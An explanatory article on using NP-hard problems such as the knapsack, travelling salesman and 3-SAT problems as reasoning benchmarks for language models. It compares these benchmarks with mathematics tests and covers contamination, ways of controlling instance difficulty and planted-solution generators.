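# NP-hard optimisation problems as a test of machine reasoning

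## What is an NP-hard optimisation problem, and how does one become a test question?

In an optimisation problem, the task is to find the best of many allowed choices, such as the shortest delivery route through a list of addresses or the fewest time slots in which a school can hold its exams without a clash. Many such problems are NP-hard, which roughly means that a fast general method for one of them would yield fast methods for tens of thousands of other problems. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years of trying.

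Researchers now also use these problems to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text in reply to a written prompt. Such a test, called a benchmark, consists of a set of questions, or a program that generates them, and a way of scoring the replies. *NPHardEval* (2023), an early example, has 900 questions across nine tasks. Its designers automated both the writing of the questions and the checking of the answers so that they could replace the questions every month. These problems suit benchmarks because a short program can generate as many new routing or packing puzzles as anyone wants, at any size. Whether a good score is a sign of good reasoning is harder to judge, and depends largely on how the puzzles work.

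### A knapsack with three items

The knapsack problem concerns a bag that can carry a limited weight and a set of items, each with a weight and a value. The task is to pack the selection with the highest total value that stays within the limit. An *instance* is one concrete case of a problem, with every number filled in. Here is an instance with a bag of capacity 10:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
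|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 24 | 4.8 |
| C | 5 | 23 | 4.6 |

A *feasible answer* follows all of the instance's rules, so here it is any selection that weighs 10 or less. An *optimal answer* is a feasible answer that no other feasible answer beats.

An obvious way to pack the bag is to take the item with the best value per unit of weight, then the next best that still fits, and so on. A goes in first, which leaves a capacity of 4. Neither B nor C fits, so the bag ends up worth 30. But B and C together weigh exactly 10 and are worth 47. The best-ratio rule is a *heuristic*, a fast method that often gives good answers but doesn't guarantee the best one. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) uses this rule as a baseline for language models.

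Checking that B and C fit and are worth 47 takes two additions. Showing that nothing beats them requires ruling out all the other selections. Three items give eight selections, counting the empty bag. Any selection that contains A has no room for anything else and is worth at most 30. The rest use only B and C, so none can be worth more than the two together, and 47 is the optimum.

That argument was short because the instance is tiny. Each added item doubles the number of possible selections, so 24 items, the most that Duchnowski and colleagues use, give about 16.8 million, and 60 items give more than a billion billion. An *exact solver* is a program that, given enough time, finds the optimum and proves that it is optimal. Many exact solvers save work as the argument about A did, by ruling out whole groups of selections at once. Duchnowski and colleagues ran two exact solvers, Gurobi and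 Google's OR-Tools, to obtain an optimal answer for every instance in their dataset.

### Yes or no, find one, find the best

The same knapsack problem has three versions. The *decision version* is a yes-or-no question, "is there a selection worth at least 40?" The *search version* is to produce such a selection. The *optimisation version*, which is the one above, is to find the selection worth the most.

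Anyone who could answer decision questions quickly could also find the best selection quickly, even though the decision version looks the weakest because a yes carries little information. The method is binary search on the threshold. The three items are worth 77 in total, so the optimum lies in the range from 0 to 77, and the search starts in the middle.

- Is there a selection worth at least 39? Yes, so the optimum is from 39 to 77.
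- At least 58? No, so it is from 39 to 57.
- At least 48? No, which leaves 39 to 47.
- At least 43? Yes. At least 45? Yes. At least 46? Yes. At least 47? Yes.

It takes seven questions to find that the optimum is 47. Each question roughly halves the range of possible values, so about thirty would be enough even if the items were worth a billion in total.

A few more questions recover the selection itself. We first ask whether 47 is still reachable without A. It is, so we discard A. If we remove B as well, 47 is no longer reachable, so B must stay, and the same is true of C. The method also works for routes, where we can make one road very long and ask whether a tour of the best length still exists.

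### P, NP and NP-hard

Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, builds its main classes out of decision (yes-or-no) questions. The class P contains those that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. One example is whether a road map has a route shorter than 100 kilometres between two towns. Doubling the input size multiplies the work by eight under n³ growth, whereas adding a single item is enough to double it under exponential growth of 2ⁿ.

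NP ("nondeterministic polynomial time", often misread as "non-polynomial") is the class of decision questions whose yes answers are quick to confirm. Whenever the answer is yes, there must be a *certificate*, a piece of extra information of modest length that lets a checker confirm the yes in polynomial time. For "is there a selection worth at least 47?", the list "B, C" is a certificate. For "at least 48?" the answer is no, and the definition of NP does not require a certificate for a no. This is one reason benchmark designers struggle to grade claims that an answer is the best possible.

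A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and if every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore be a fast method for all of NP. Three of these problems come up constantly in tests of language models, alongside the knapsack:

- **Travelling salesman.** An instance is a list of cities with the distance between each pair, and the task is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. In the decision version the question is whether a round trip of at most some length D exists.
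- **Graph colouring.** An instance is a network of points, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to colour the points with as few colours as possible so that no two joined points match. The exam timetable is a colouring problem, with exams as points, time slots as colours, and a line between any two exams that share a student.
- **3-SAT.** An instance is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which is an "or" of three variables or their negations, such as "x or y or not z". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true at once.

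An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but it need not be in NP itself. Finding the shortest tour, for example, is NP-hard but not in NP, because NP contains only yes/no questions.

Benchmarks do not always apply these labels correctly. *NPHardEval* has three tiers, P, NP-complete and NP-hard, and puts the decision version of the travelling salesman problem in the middle tier and the shortest-tour version in the top one. It describes the top tier as problems that do not reduce to NP-complete ones. That is true only in a narrow sense, because binary search turns a fast method for the decision version into a fast method for the shortest tour. It also classes the knapsack problem as NP-complete but words it as a maximisation problem, which by the usual definitions is NP-hard rather than NP-complete. A drop in scores from the middle tier to the top one may well be real,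 but a jump in complexity class is a poor explanation for it.

The P versus NP problem is whether P and NP are the same class. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI of a simpler, algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, including the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who does not expect to live to see a proof. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Fortnow writes with Bill Gasarch, Fortnow adds that the formal answer and the practical one could differ. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, or the classes might differ while existing software copes well with the cases people care about.

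### What the label does not tell about ten cities

NP-hardness concerns how fast a method's work on the worst instances must grow as instance size increases without limit, so it does not determine how hard any one instance is.

Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, counting a trip and its reverse as one. A laptop can compute the length of every one in a moment, so a ten-city question is trivial for a computer even though it is an instance of an NP-hard problem.

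There are much faster methods than trying every trip. Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, found one in the early 1960s, and *Travelling Salesman via dynamic programming* (Bortin, 2026) gives a formal, computer-checked development of it. For every group of cities, and every city in the group that could come last, the method records the shortest path that leaves home, passes through the whole group and stops at that last city. Each record is worked out from the records for groups one city smaller. For n cities, the number of steps grows roughly as n² times 2ⁿ. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, compared with about 60 million billion possible round trips. The growth is still exponential, and 60 cities is already hopeless, but the size at which the trouble starts depends heavily on the method.

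Theorists conjectured in 1999 that 3-SAT needs exponential time, meaning at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, AI models at two companies found algorithms that refute this. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, found by a Claude model, in which the exponent grows more slowly than n, and OpenAI published a similar result at about the same time. Neither method runs in polynomial time, so they don't settle P versus NP.

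OpenAI's algorithm gives no speedup on any formula that a computer could store. Szeider worked through its parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. The algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem even in theory, because translating it into 3-SAT inflates the number of variables too much, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ time.

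Ordinary instances of NP-hard problems are often easy. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that current software can solve or closely approximate many practical cases of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) advises students who want to see a hard instance to look for one.

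Randomly generated instances are not always hard either. Duchnowski and colleagues ran simple heuristics on 150 random instances each of the knapsack, travelling salesman and graph colouring problems. The knapsack instances had 4 to 24 items, and the others had 4 to 9 cities or points. The best-ratio rule found the optimum in 75.3% of the knapsack instances, while always moving to the nearest unvisited city gave the shortest tour in only 30.7% of cases. The graph colouring rule took the points in order, from most neighbours to fewest, and gave each the first colour that did not clash. It was optimal in 98% of cases. A language model that scored 90% on those colouring questions would have done worse than this simple rule, which is why designers look for ways to make instances harder than random ones.

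### From an instance to a score

Most of these benchmarks go from an instance to a score in much the same way. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines two functions for each of 25 NP-complete problems. One generates an instance from a few settings, which for 3-SAT include the numbers of variables and clauses. The other takes the instance and a proposed solution and returns true or false, along with the reason for any failure.

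The instance is then written as a prompt. Duchnowski and colleagues describe a colouring instance in plain English, with four nodes and connections between nodes 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. The model must colour the nodes with as few colours as possible so that no two connected nodes share a colour. (Two colours are enough, one for nodes 1 and 2 and the other for 3 and 4.) For the three-item knapsack, a prompt would list the weights and values, state the capacity, and tell the model to finish with the letters of the chosen items and nothing else. The fixed format lets a program extract the answer from the reply without a human reader.

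The program can then sort the replies. Duchnowski and colleagues use four main categories, which are easy to see on the knapsack:

| Reply | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph about packing with no list of items | Incompatible | The program cannot read it as a selection |
| A, B | Erroneous | Weight 11 exceeds the capacity of 10 |
| A | Suboptimal | Feasible, but worth 30 |
| B, C | Optimal | Feasible and worth 47 |

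To tell the last two rows apart, the program needs the optimum, 47, in advance, so Duchnowski and colleagues needed exact solvers before they could grade anything. Yang and colleagues avoid that step by posing the search version. Their travelling-salesman instances come with a target length, and the checker only has to confirm that the answer is a tour no longer than the target. They rejected plain yes/no questions because a model can guess the answer.

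What the model writes before its final answer also affects the result. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps a model writes out, such as adding up weights or trying a selection and dropping it. Duchnowski and colleagues elicit one by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt or by first showing the model a worked example. A *reasoning model* doesn't need such a prompt because it has been trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. The automatic check covers only the final answer, so a model that happens to reach "B, C" after muddled arithmetic gets the same mark as one that ruled out every alternative.

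## Why test reasoning with these problems rather than school or competition mathematics?

Mathematics questions are the more familiar way to test a language model's reasoning, and three sources of them come up again and again.

GSM8K (short for Grade School Math 8K) is a fixed set of 8,792 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In a typical problem, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents after that, and the solver must find the price of an hour's call (31 dollars). The model writes out its working, and a program compares its final number with the stored answer.

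The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong US high-school students, with two 15-problem exams each year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it by exact match. That makes AIME a convenient test for research in other areas too. For example, *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses it.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems a year for the best school-age mathematicians of each country. Contestants must write full proofs. Experts mark each proof out of 7, so a perfect score is 42.

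| Test | Where the questions come from | What makes them hard | How an answer gets its mark | Scores of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One fixed set | Keeping track of several steps | Match with a stored number | From about 35% to 95% within three years |
| AIME | 30 new problems a year | Finding the idea that makes the calculation short | Match with a whole number from 0 to 999 | 95% on the 2025 papers |
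| Olympiad | 6 new problems a year | Inventing a proof and writing it without gaps | Experts award up to 7 points a problem | 35 of 42 in 2025, 42 of 42 in 2026 |
| Generated NP-hard problems | A program, in any quantity | Size and structure of the instance | A program checks the proposed solution | Depends on the size chosen |

### How the mathematics tests wore out

Yang and colleagues cite rising scores on GSM8K as a reason for building a different kind of test. Scores may have risen because models learned to do school arithmetic, or because the questions, which are all public, were in their training data. Researchers call the second possibility contamination.

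In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two by changing the questions. They turned 100 items from the GSM8K test set into templates, replacing the names and numbers with variables and setting conditions that keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions from each template, then made harder variants by adding clauses. In the phone example, one extra clause lowers the price again to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost of the hour's call to 24 dollars. A second gives a 25% discount on bills over 10 dollars, which brings the cost to 18 dollars.

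A last variant adds a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The scores below, in per cent, are for three of the 25 models.

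| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the reworded ones, as they would if contamination had raised their scores. But the gaps are small for the stronger models, and researchers dispute whether they are statistically significant. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the first analysis ignored the sampling error in a score on 100 original questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, which they reject. Sampling error can't explain GPT-4o's 32-point drop in the last column.

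Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. Their figures for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, only partly fit that reading. Its accuracy barely fell on problems with two extra clauses, but fell by nearly 19 points on problems with an irrelevant one. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful, and it showed how much a single score on a fixed set of problems can hide.

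The evidence of contamination is stronger for AIME. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's score on the 2024 papers, which had been online for a year, with its score on the new 2025 papers. It used human results to correct for differences in difficulty, so that a score that beat 90% of contestants in one year, for example, was treated as equivalent to the score that beat 90% in the other. Many models scored higher on the 2024 papers than their 2025 scores would predict after this correction, often by 10% to 20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40%. The discrepancy was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a less prominent contest, probably because fewer of its problems end up in training data.

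Even new contests can include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the AIME 2025 problems and found similar versions of eight of the 30. These were mostly easier problems, so the team doubts that the overlap distorted the overall results.

In any case, model scores on the contest were by then close to the maximum. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 papers, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants, although the model was released some months after the papers.

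Models took longer to do well at the olympiad because it demands proofs. In 2025 Balunovic and colleagues gave that summer's problems to six publicly available models. Each model wrote 32 attempts at every problem and then picked its best through a knockout tournament. GPT-5 came first with 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal. One of the human judges estimated that without the selection step the scores would have dropped below 10%. Other systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points on the same problems, enough for gold.

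In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company RedNote (also known as Xiaohongshu), scored 42 out of 42 at the maths Olympiad (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Huawei announced a perfect result in the same week. According to the Ukrainian news report *Наздогнав людей* (InternetUA, 2026), the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and RedNote submitted its solutions to the organisers for marking. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

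### The case for a generator

*NPHardEval* argued for another kind of test in 2023, on the grounds that question-answering and mathematics sets mix reasoning with memorised knowledge and do not measure how much reasoning a question takes. The prompt for a knapsack problem contains everything the solver needs, so there is no theorem to recall or cultural reference to recognise, and the number of items gives at least a rough measure of the work.

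They also left out tasks with heavy calculation, such as multiplying matrices, on the grounds that language models were poor at arithmetic and their mistakes would obscure how well they reasoned. But the remaining problems still involve some arithmetic. Packing a knapsack means adding up weights, so a model that searches sensibly but adds badly can still get the wrong answer. Prior knowledge can also help, since textbooks describe standard methods for every one of these problems.

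Yang and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a list of requirements. They want a benchmark to last, and they think it will do so only if it can scale in four respects:

- *Complexity*: the generator can produce harder problems whenever models improve, so the test does not run out of room as GSM8K did.
- *Instances*: it can produce unlimited new questions at any level, so a model gains nothing from memorising old ones.
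- *Oversight*: a program can check an answer quickly however hard the problem becomes, so marking never depends on experts.
- *Coverage*: the problem types matter in practice, as routing and scheduling do, and are not just puzzles.

GSM8K fails the first two criteria because it is a fixed list of problems. AIME does well on oversight, but it adds only 30 new problems a year, at whatever level the organisers choose. The olympiad is weak on oversight because marking a proof takes experts.

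The same requirements explain why Yang and colleagues chose NP-complete problems. If a problem is in P, a model allowed to run code can write a fast standard algorithm and skip the reasoning. For an NP-hard optimisation problem, it is hard to confirm that an answer is the best. In theory, NP-complete problems avoid both difficulties.

Yang and colleagues argue, less convincingly, that these problems are a universal foundation for testing problem-solving because every problem in NP translates into any NP-complete one. The translation is a theorem, but it concerns the work a computer must do as instances grow. It does not imply that a language model that is good at colouring graphs will be good at planning routes. Yang and colleagues fault a rival benchmark, built on a single type of logic puzzle, because skill on one puzzle need not carry over to other problems. They also found that the ranking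 of models changed from one NP-complete problem to the next, which suggests that the same objection applies to their own 25 problems, though less severely.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the difficulty setting in practice, using a generator for combinatorial problems in which the solver must find an arrangement that satisfies a list of constraints or report that none exists. Pati and colleagues released an easier set of 266 instances, then ran the generator at harder settings to obtain 329 more without writing any new questions by hand. The average score of the leading models, working without tools, fell from 80.5% to 42.0%. However, the harder set includes only instances that at least one leading model had failed, so part of the fall comes from this selection rather than from the settings.

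Generating unlimited fresh instances guards against memorised answers much better than against practised methods. Balunovic and colleagues criticise tests that put new numbers into old mathematics problems, because the reworked problems still require the same pattern of reasoning. This also applies to a generated knapsack instance, which is a decades-old problem with new weights and values. AI developers can run the generators too, and some researchers already train models on such problems, hoping to improve their general reasoning.

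### What mathematics tests that search does not

Every problem that Yang and colleagues use comes down to finding one object in a finite, though enormous, collection, which isn't true of much of mathematics.

The numbers 1 to 8 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three evenly spaced numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, have the same colour. One solution is to colour 1, 2, 5 and 6 red and the rest blue, and there are only twelve evenly spaced triples to check. This is impossible with the numbers 1 to 9, which a program can confirm by searching all 512 colourings.

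In 1927 the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden proved the general result that, for any number of colours and any length of evenly spaced run, every colouring of a long enough list of consecutive whole numbers contains a run of that length in a single colour. This statement covers infinitely many cases, so no search through colourings could establish it. The proof depends on choosing the right intermediate statements, and the question gives no hint of what they are. Olympiad problems are far smaller, but they test the same abilities: inventing a useful intermediate step, seeing what several cases have in common, and giving an argument that covers all of them. A model could be excellent at finding colourings and have none of these abilities. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do mathematical research therefore learns more from olympiad problems than from colouring problems, for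 as long as models still differ in their olympiad results.

MathConstruct, a benchmark by several of the researchers behind MathArena, falls between the two kinds of test. It consists of olympiad problems whose answer is an object that a program can check, and Pati and colleagues note that many of these problems are NP-hard. The colouring of 1 to 8 would be a simple example of such an answer. Finding the object may take ingenuity, and marking it needs no expert. However, Balunovic and colleagues concede that benchmarks of this type usually take a lot of manual work. The program also does not check the proof that nothing better exists, which is the other half of many olympiad solutions.

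Changing the questions regularly can also reduce saturation and contamination in mathematics tests. MathArena began by testing models on each contest as soon as it took place. By 2026 that was not enough, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena has retired all its competition tests because of these two problems. It now uses three tests drawn from newly published research papers.

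The first, ArXivMath, consists of questions with a single final answer that a recent paper established. In the second, BrokenArXiv, the model is asked to prove a false statement and earns full marks only if it points out that the statement is false. The third, ArXivLean, requires a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

ArXivLean weakens the claim that only problems like 3-SAT combine hard questions with answers that are easy to check. A Lean proof is a certificate in much the same sense as a satisfying assignment, since it may be very hard to find but a machine can check it without an expert's judgement. Dekoninck and colleagues add that the difficulty has no obvious upper limit, because one could write unsolved problems in Lean and ask for a proof or disproof of each. For now, however, human reviewers keep only statements whose proofs are reasonable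 to write in Lean, because models score close to zero without that filter.

New research questions are less expensive to produce than one might expect. Yang and colleagues object that benchmarks which stay current by adding new problems need a great deal of human labour, but Dekoninck and colleagues report that a monthly edition of ArXivMath takes about 100 dollars in model fees and one day of human review. Answering generated questions can cost more than that. For example, Yang and colleagues paid 522 dollars to run o3-mini alone through their own benchmark. Still, ArXivMath skipped July 2026 for lack of funds, which a generator would not have had to do.

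Research questions also quickly become too easy for the best models. In August 2026 Dekoninck and colleagues made the questions harder, giving more weight to problems that had been open until the source paper solved them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol nevertheless answered 96.5% of that month's ArXivMath questions correctly, and 90.4% of October's. It scored 80.2% on October's BrokenArXiv. Only ArXivLean was still difficult, with a best score of 47.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

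Tests based on generated problems and tests based on research mathematics both need updating to stay difficult. For generated problems, someone has to raise the generator's settings, while research mathematics requires new theorems and people to check that the questions are sound. A clear advantage of generated problems is that an experimenter can change one feature of an instance, such as its size, and hold everything else fixed. Olympiad problems don't allow such precise control over difficulty.

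### What would a human score mean?

Competitions come with human results, which make their scores easy to interpret. On the Harvard-MIT tournament of February 2025, GPT-5 scored 88.3%, against 66.8% for the top 1% of participants. The comparison is limited because contestants work against the clock and have often trained for years, so they represent neither the general public nor professional mathematicians. Human results also let researchers compare one year's paper with another's, as the AIME analysis showed. Generated problems need human results less for this purpose, because a generator can produce a new batch at exactly the same settings.

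*Human Performance on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (1996), by the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod, reports two experiments in which people looked for the shortest tour through 10 or 20 points on a page. The participants' tours came close to the best known ones and were far better than those from three well-known heuristics. The difficulty depended less on the total number of points than on how many lay inside the outer boundary. MacGregor and Ormerod concluded that people relied largely on perception, seeing the overall shape and following it round.

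Such a result can't be fairly compared with a language model's score on ten cities, because a model that works from text receives only a list of distances, 45 for ten cities and 190 for twenty. A person given the same list would lose the map that made the task easy. Some instances have no map at all, because a generator can draw the distances at random, and there may then be no way to place points on a page that matches them.

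A person's score depends on the test conditions as much as on the format. Someone with a pencil and ten minutes would struggle with a 24-item knapsack problem but would get it right every time with a laptop and an exact solver, so neither score is *the* human level. For most purposes, a program such as the simple colouring rule described earlier is a more informative comparison, because its method is known and anyone can run it on the same instances.

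## How is the difficulty of an instance controlled?

Random instances of an NP-hard problem are often easy, so a benchmark designer who wants difficult questions has to do more than generate them at random. The methods range from adding cities to a travelling salesman problem to keeping only the questions that a language model gets wrong. Each method also changes what a score on the test means.

### Size

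Instance size is the easiest setting to change, and a designer can plot accuracy against it. The number of possible answers grows quickly with size, but it is a poor measure of the work a good method needs. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments whether its clauses contain two variables or three, yet Cook and Mitchell (1997) note that formulas with two-variable clauses can be solved in linear time.

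The size of an instance can be a misleading guide to its difficulty, even within a single NP-hard problem. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) timed Concorde, the standard exact solver for the travelling salesman problem, on 58 instances from the public library TSPLIB, all with 300 cities or fewer. The median time was about a tenth of a second. A hand-crafted instance with only 20 cities took Concorde about half a minute. One common type of random instance, in which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A, even becomes easier as the number of cities grows, provided the distances stay within a fixed range.

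For a language model, a larger instance also means a longer prompt. In the shortest common superstring problem, which asks for a short string that contains all the strings on a list, Yang and colleagues used prompts of more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) at the highest difficulty level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved over half of these instances, while every other model solved fewer than 20%. Yang and colleagues attribute Claude's lead to its handling of long texts. Accuracy can therefore fall with size because the model has trouble reading and keeping track of the input, as well as because the search is harder.

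### Clause density

For 3-SAT, designers can also set the clause density, which is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. The usual generator picks three variables at random for each clause and negates each with probability one half. At low density, clauses seldom conflict and almost every formula has many satisfying assignments, while at high density almost every formula has none. For large formulas, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable happens in a narrow range around 4.27 clauses per variable. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with the freezing of water.

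In 1991 Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported that the hard instances of many problems lie at boundaries of this kind. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) found that solver time on random formulas first rises and then falls as the number of clauses per variable increases. With few clauses, a solver that guesses values soon finds one of the many solutions. With a great many clauses, each wrong guess quickly leads to a contradiction, so the solver can rule out large groups of assignments at once. In between, a formula has few solutions or none, and the solver may not detect a wrong guess until it has made many more.

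Density, the number of clauses per variable, has a large effect on solving time. In the timings by Fravel and colleagues, the solver MiniSat took 0.94 seconds to show that a random formula with 200 variables and 854 clauses, a density of 4.27, has no solution. With 1,000 clauses, a density of 5, the slowest formula found in a long random search took 0.07 seconds.

A short calculation shows roughly where the transition must fall. Take any one assignment of true and false to the variables. A clause rules out one of the eight combinations of its three variables, so the assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and m independent clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the average number of satisfying assignments is

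$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m$$

A random 3-SAT formula with 20 variables and 85 clauses, a density of 4.25, has about 12 satisfying assignments on average (1,048,576 × 0.0000118). The table gives the average at other densities.

| Clauses per variable | 20 variables | 200 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 348 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 4.25 | 12 | 8.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 1.7 | 164 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

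The average number of solutions drops below one at a density of about 5.19, and well beyond that point large formulas almost never have a solution. The actual transition comes at a lower density because satisfying assignments tend to form clumps, as Achlioptas, Jia and Moore observe in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, so a few formulas have enormous numbers of them and many have none. At density 5, a 200-variable formula has 164 solutions on average, yet nearly all such formulas are unsatisfiable.

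The table also shows why the transition is blurred in small formulas. The proportion of satisfiable formulas can't exceed the average number of solutions. At density 6, this means that at most 11.5% of 20-variable formulas can be satisfiable, compared with fewer than one in two billion 200-variable formulas. Whether a few clauses happen to clash can decide the outcome in a small formula, but such chance effects average out in a large one. Generating 20-variable formulas at density 4.27 therefore produces some with dozens of solutions and others with none.

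Density sets the typical difficulty of a batch of formulas, but a single formula can be far from typical. Gent and Walsh (1996) confirmed that random 3-SAT is typically hard at the transition, and also found regions where formulas are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard.

A benchmark can use density to vary difficulty while keeping the number of variables fixed. But density also changes the proportion of satisfiable formulas, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" would score very well at low density and very badly at high density. The formulas that slow down a solver also may not be the ones a language model gets wrong.

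### The numbers in a knapsack

The difficulty of a knapsack instance depends largely on its numbers. In a 2005 paper on where the hard knapsack problems are, the computer scientist David Pisinger made difficult instances by putting larger numbers into standard types of instance and by designing new types for which solvers' estimates of the best possible value are poor.

A knapsack instance with small numbers can be solved by going through the items one at a time and keeping a table of the highest value that fits into each capacity up to the limit. For 24 items and a capacity of 1,000, this takes about 24,000 steps, against 16.8 million possible selections. If the capacity is a trillion, filling the table takes more work than checking every selection. In *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols*, Mandrà, Munoz-Bauza and colleagues (2023)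 note that a similar method exists for the subset-sum problem, which asks for a selection of numbers that add up to an exact target, and that exponentially hard instances of such problems need exponentially large numbers.

Counting the possible totals also shows why small numbers make for easy instances. If 24 items weigh at most 100 each, every selection weighs between 0 and 2,400. The 16.8 million selections then share at most 2,401 different totals, or about 7,000 selections per total on average, so many selections may fill the bag exactly. If the weights run up to a million, there are more possible totals than selections, and an exact fit becomes rare.

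Difficulty also depends on how the items' values relate to their weights. When some items have much more value per unit of weight than others, the best-ratio rule settles all but a few borderline items. When every item is worth exactly its weight, all the ratios equal 1 and the rule can't rank the items. Suppose a bag has capacity 55 and the items weigh 31, 27, 23, 18 and 14. Taking the heaviest item that fits each time gives 31 and 23, a total of 54. The only selection that reaches 55 is 23, 18 and 14, which leaves out the two heaviest items.

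Larger numbers give a model that works without code more digits to add, so arithmetic mistakes affect its score more. Tying value to weight makes choosing the items harder without making the arithmetic harder.

### Planting a solution

Planting means choosing a solution first and building the instance around it. For 3-SAT, the generator picks a random assignment, then draws random clauses and discards every clause that the assignment violates. The designer therefore knows at least one solution to the formula, however many variables it has. The alternative is to draw ordinary random formulas and remove the unsatisfiable ones with an exact solver. Achlioptas and colleagues point out that this greatly limits the size and difficulty of the instances, since the solver has to handle all of them.

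A designer who knows a solution can also reveal part of it. In certain instances, Pati and colleagues fix some variables to their values in a known solution and include those values in the prompt. This reduces the search without changing the size of the problem.

Planting has a serious weakness because the clauses leak information about the hidden solution. There are eight ways to put negations on a clause's three variables, and the generator rejects only the one in which all three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation) disagree with the hidden solution. The seven remaining patterns contain 21 literals, and 12 of them agree with the hidden solution. A literal therefore agrees with probability 4/7, instead of the 1/2 expected by chance.

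At density 4.27, a variable appears in about 13 clauses. A majority vote, which sets each variable to the value that most of its appearances favour, matches the hidden solution for about 70% of variables and becomes more reliable as clauses are added. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) state in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that majority voting solves such formulas in linear time. A language model could make substantial progress by the same kind of counting, with hardly any logical deduction.

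Naive planting also favours formulas with many solutions. A formula with 100 satisfying assignments can arise from any of 100 hidden solutions, so the generator is 100 times as likely to produce it as a formula of the same length with only one.

Achlioptas and colleagues tried to cancel the bias by hiding two solutions, an assignment and its opposite, and rejecting clauses that either of them violates. Each variable then appears about equally often with and without negation. The formulas were about as hard as random ones for the solvers they tested. However, *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2005) reports that WalkSAT solves them in polynomial time. WalkSAT starts from a random assignment and flips one variable at a time. Once a few variables happen to match one of the two hidden solutions, the variables that share clauses with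 them tend to end up matching it too.

Jia and colleagues went back to a single hidden solution and changed how often each type of clause appears. If t of a clause's literals agree with the hidden solution, the generator chooses the clause with probability proportional to qᵗ, with q below 1, so clauses that agree more with the solution are rarer. Literals agree and disagree with the solution equally often when q² + q = 1, which gives q ≈ 0.618.

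| Literals that agree with the hidden solution | Naive planting (q = 1) | Balanced planting (q ≈ 0.618) |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 42.9% of clauses | 57.3% |
| Two of three | 42.9% | 35.4% |
| Three of three | 14.3% | 7.3% |
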